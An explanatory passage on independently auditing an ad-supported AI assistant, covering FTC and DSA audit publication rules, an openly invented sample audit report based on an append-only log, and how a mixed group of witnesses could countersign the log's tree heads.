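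In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the order. The assessor now has to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. For an assistant with ads, the equivalent would be an auditor who opens commitments, reruns answers and gets invoices from advertisers. Interviewing the engineers who built the separation between ads and answers would not be enough.

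### What an auditor may publish

OpenAI must publish each DSA audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the Irish regulator receive the full text. A newly designated service has a year to complete its first audit, so the public might not see the first report on ChatGPT until about April 2028. Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge, without exposing personal data. The FTC can publish less, because it generally has to protect trade secrets. The public saw only a redacted version of PwC's assessment of Facebook.

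An auditor who used an append-only log could publish quite a lot without revealing a conversation or a bid. An invented report might read as follows:

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Log examined | Tree head of 31 March, with its root and the witnesses' signatures |
| Sample | 3,000 records, with their positions and the random number used for the draw |
| Commitments opened | 2,996 records in full |
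| Not opened | Four records, all deleted at users' request according to the log |
| Sponsor instructions found | None in the 2,996 contexts |
| Outside evidence | Invoices from 40 advertisers, all matched to ad-decision records |

Anyone could use the random number to confirm that the auditor had drawn the records at random instead of picking convenient ones. Another auditor could ask for the same records and compare results. The report would not reveal what the 2,996 users had asked.

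The provider and auditor should agree in advance that the auditor will publish the results whatever they are. If each report needs the provider's approval, the provider could release only the clean ones, and readers could not tell how many audits had taken place. Logging the start of each audit as its own entry would let readers see when a report is missing.

### Who should witness the log

A witness countersigns the log's tree heads and sees only sizes and hashes, so it doesn't need an auditor's access rights. Receiving a tree head every minute, with a consistency proof of about 3 kilobytes, adds up to roughly 1.6 gigabytes of data a year. Almost any organization could serve as a witness, and the choice depends on whom users should trust.

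A regulator such as Coimisiún na Meán would be a natural witness because it does not depend on the provider's business and could act at once if the provider presented two conflicting tree heads. But users outside Europe might not trust it, and governments can put pressure on regulators.

An audit firm would have the technical staff and a contract requiring it to keep the service running. Its dependence on the provider's fees matters less here than in an audit, because the check is automatic and two conflicting signatures would be permanent evidence against the firm. But if the same firm also audited the log, it might have to investigate its own signatures.

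The public trusts universities, newspapers and consumer groups most. The German federation that tested the seven ad archives, for instance, could be a witness. Such groups might stop, though, since a university project may end when its grant does and no law would oblige a volunteer to continue.

A mixed group would make up for some of these weaknesses. For example, the witnesses could be two regulators, two audit firms and three public organizations, and users could accept a tree head only if at least five of the seven had signed it. The log could keep running if any two witnesses went offline. To get two conflicting tree heads accepted, the provider would need at least three witnesses to sign both, so the two audit firms would not be enough, even if the provider paid them both.
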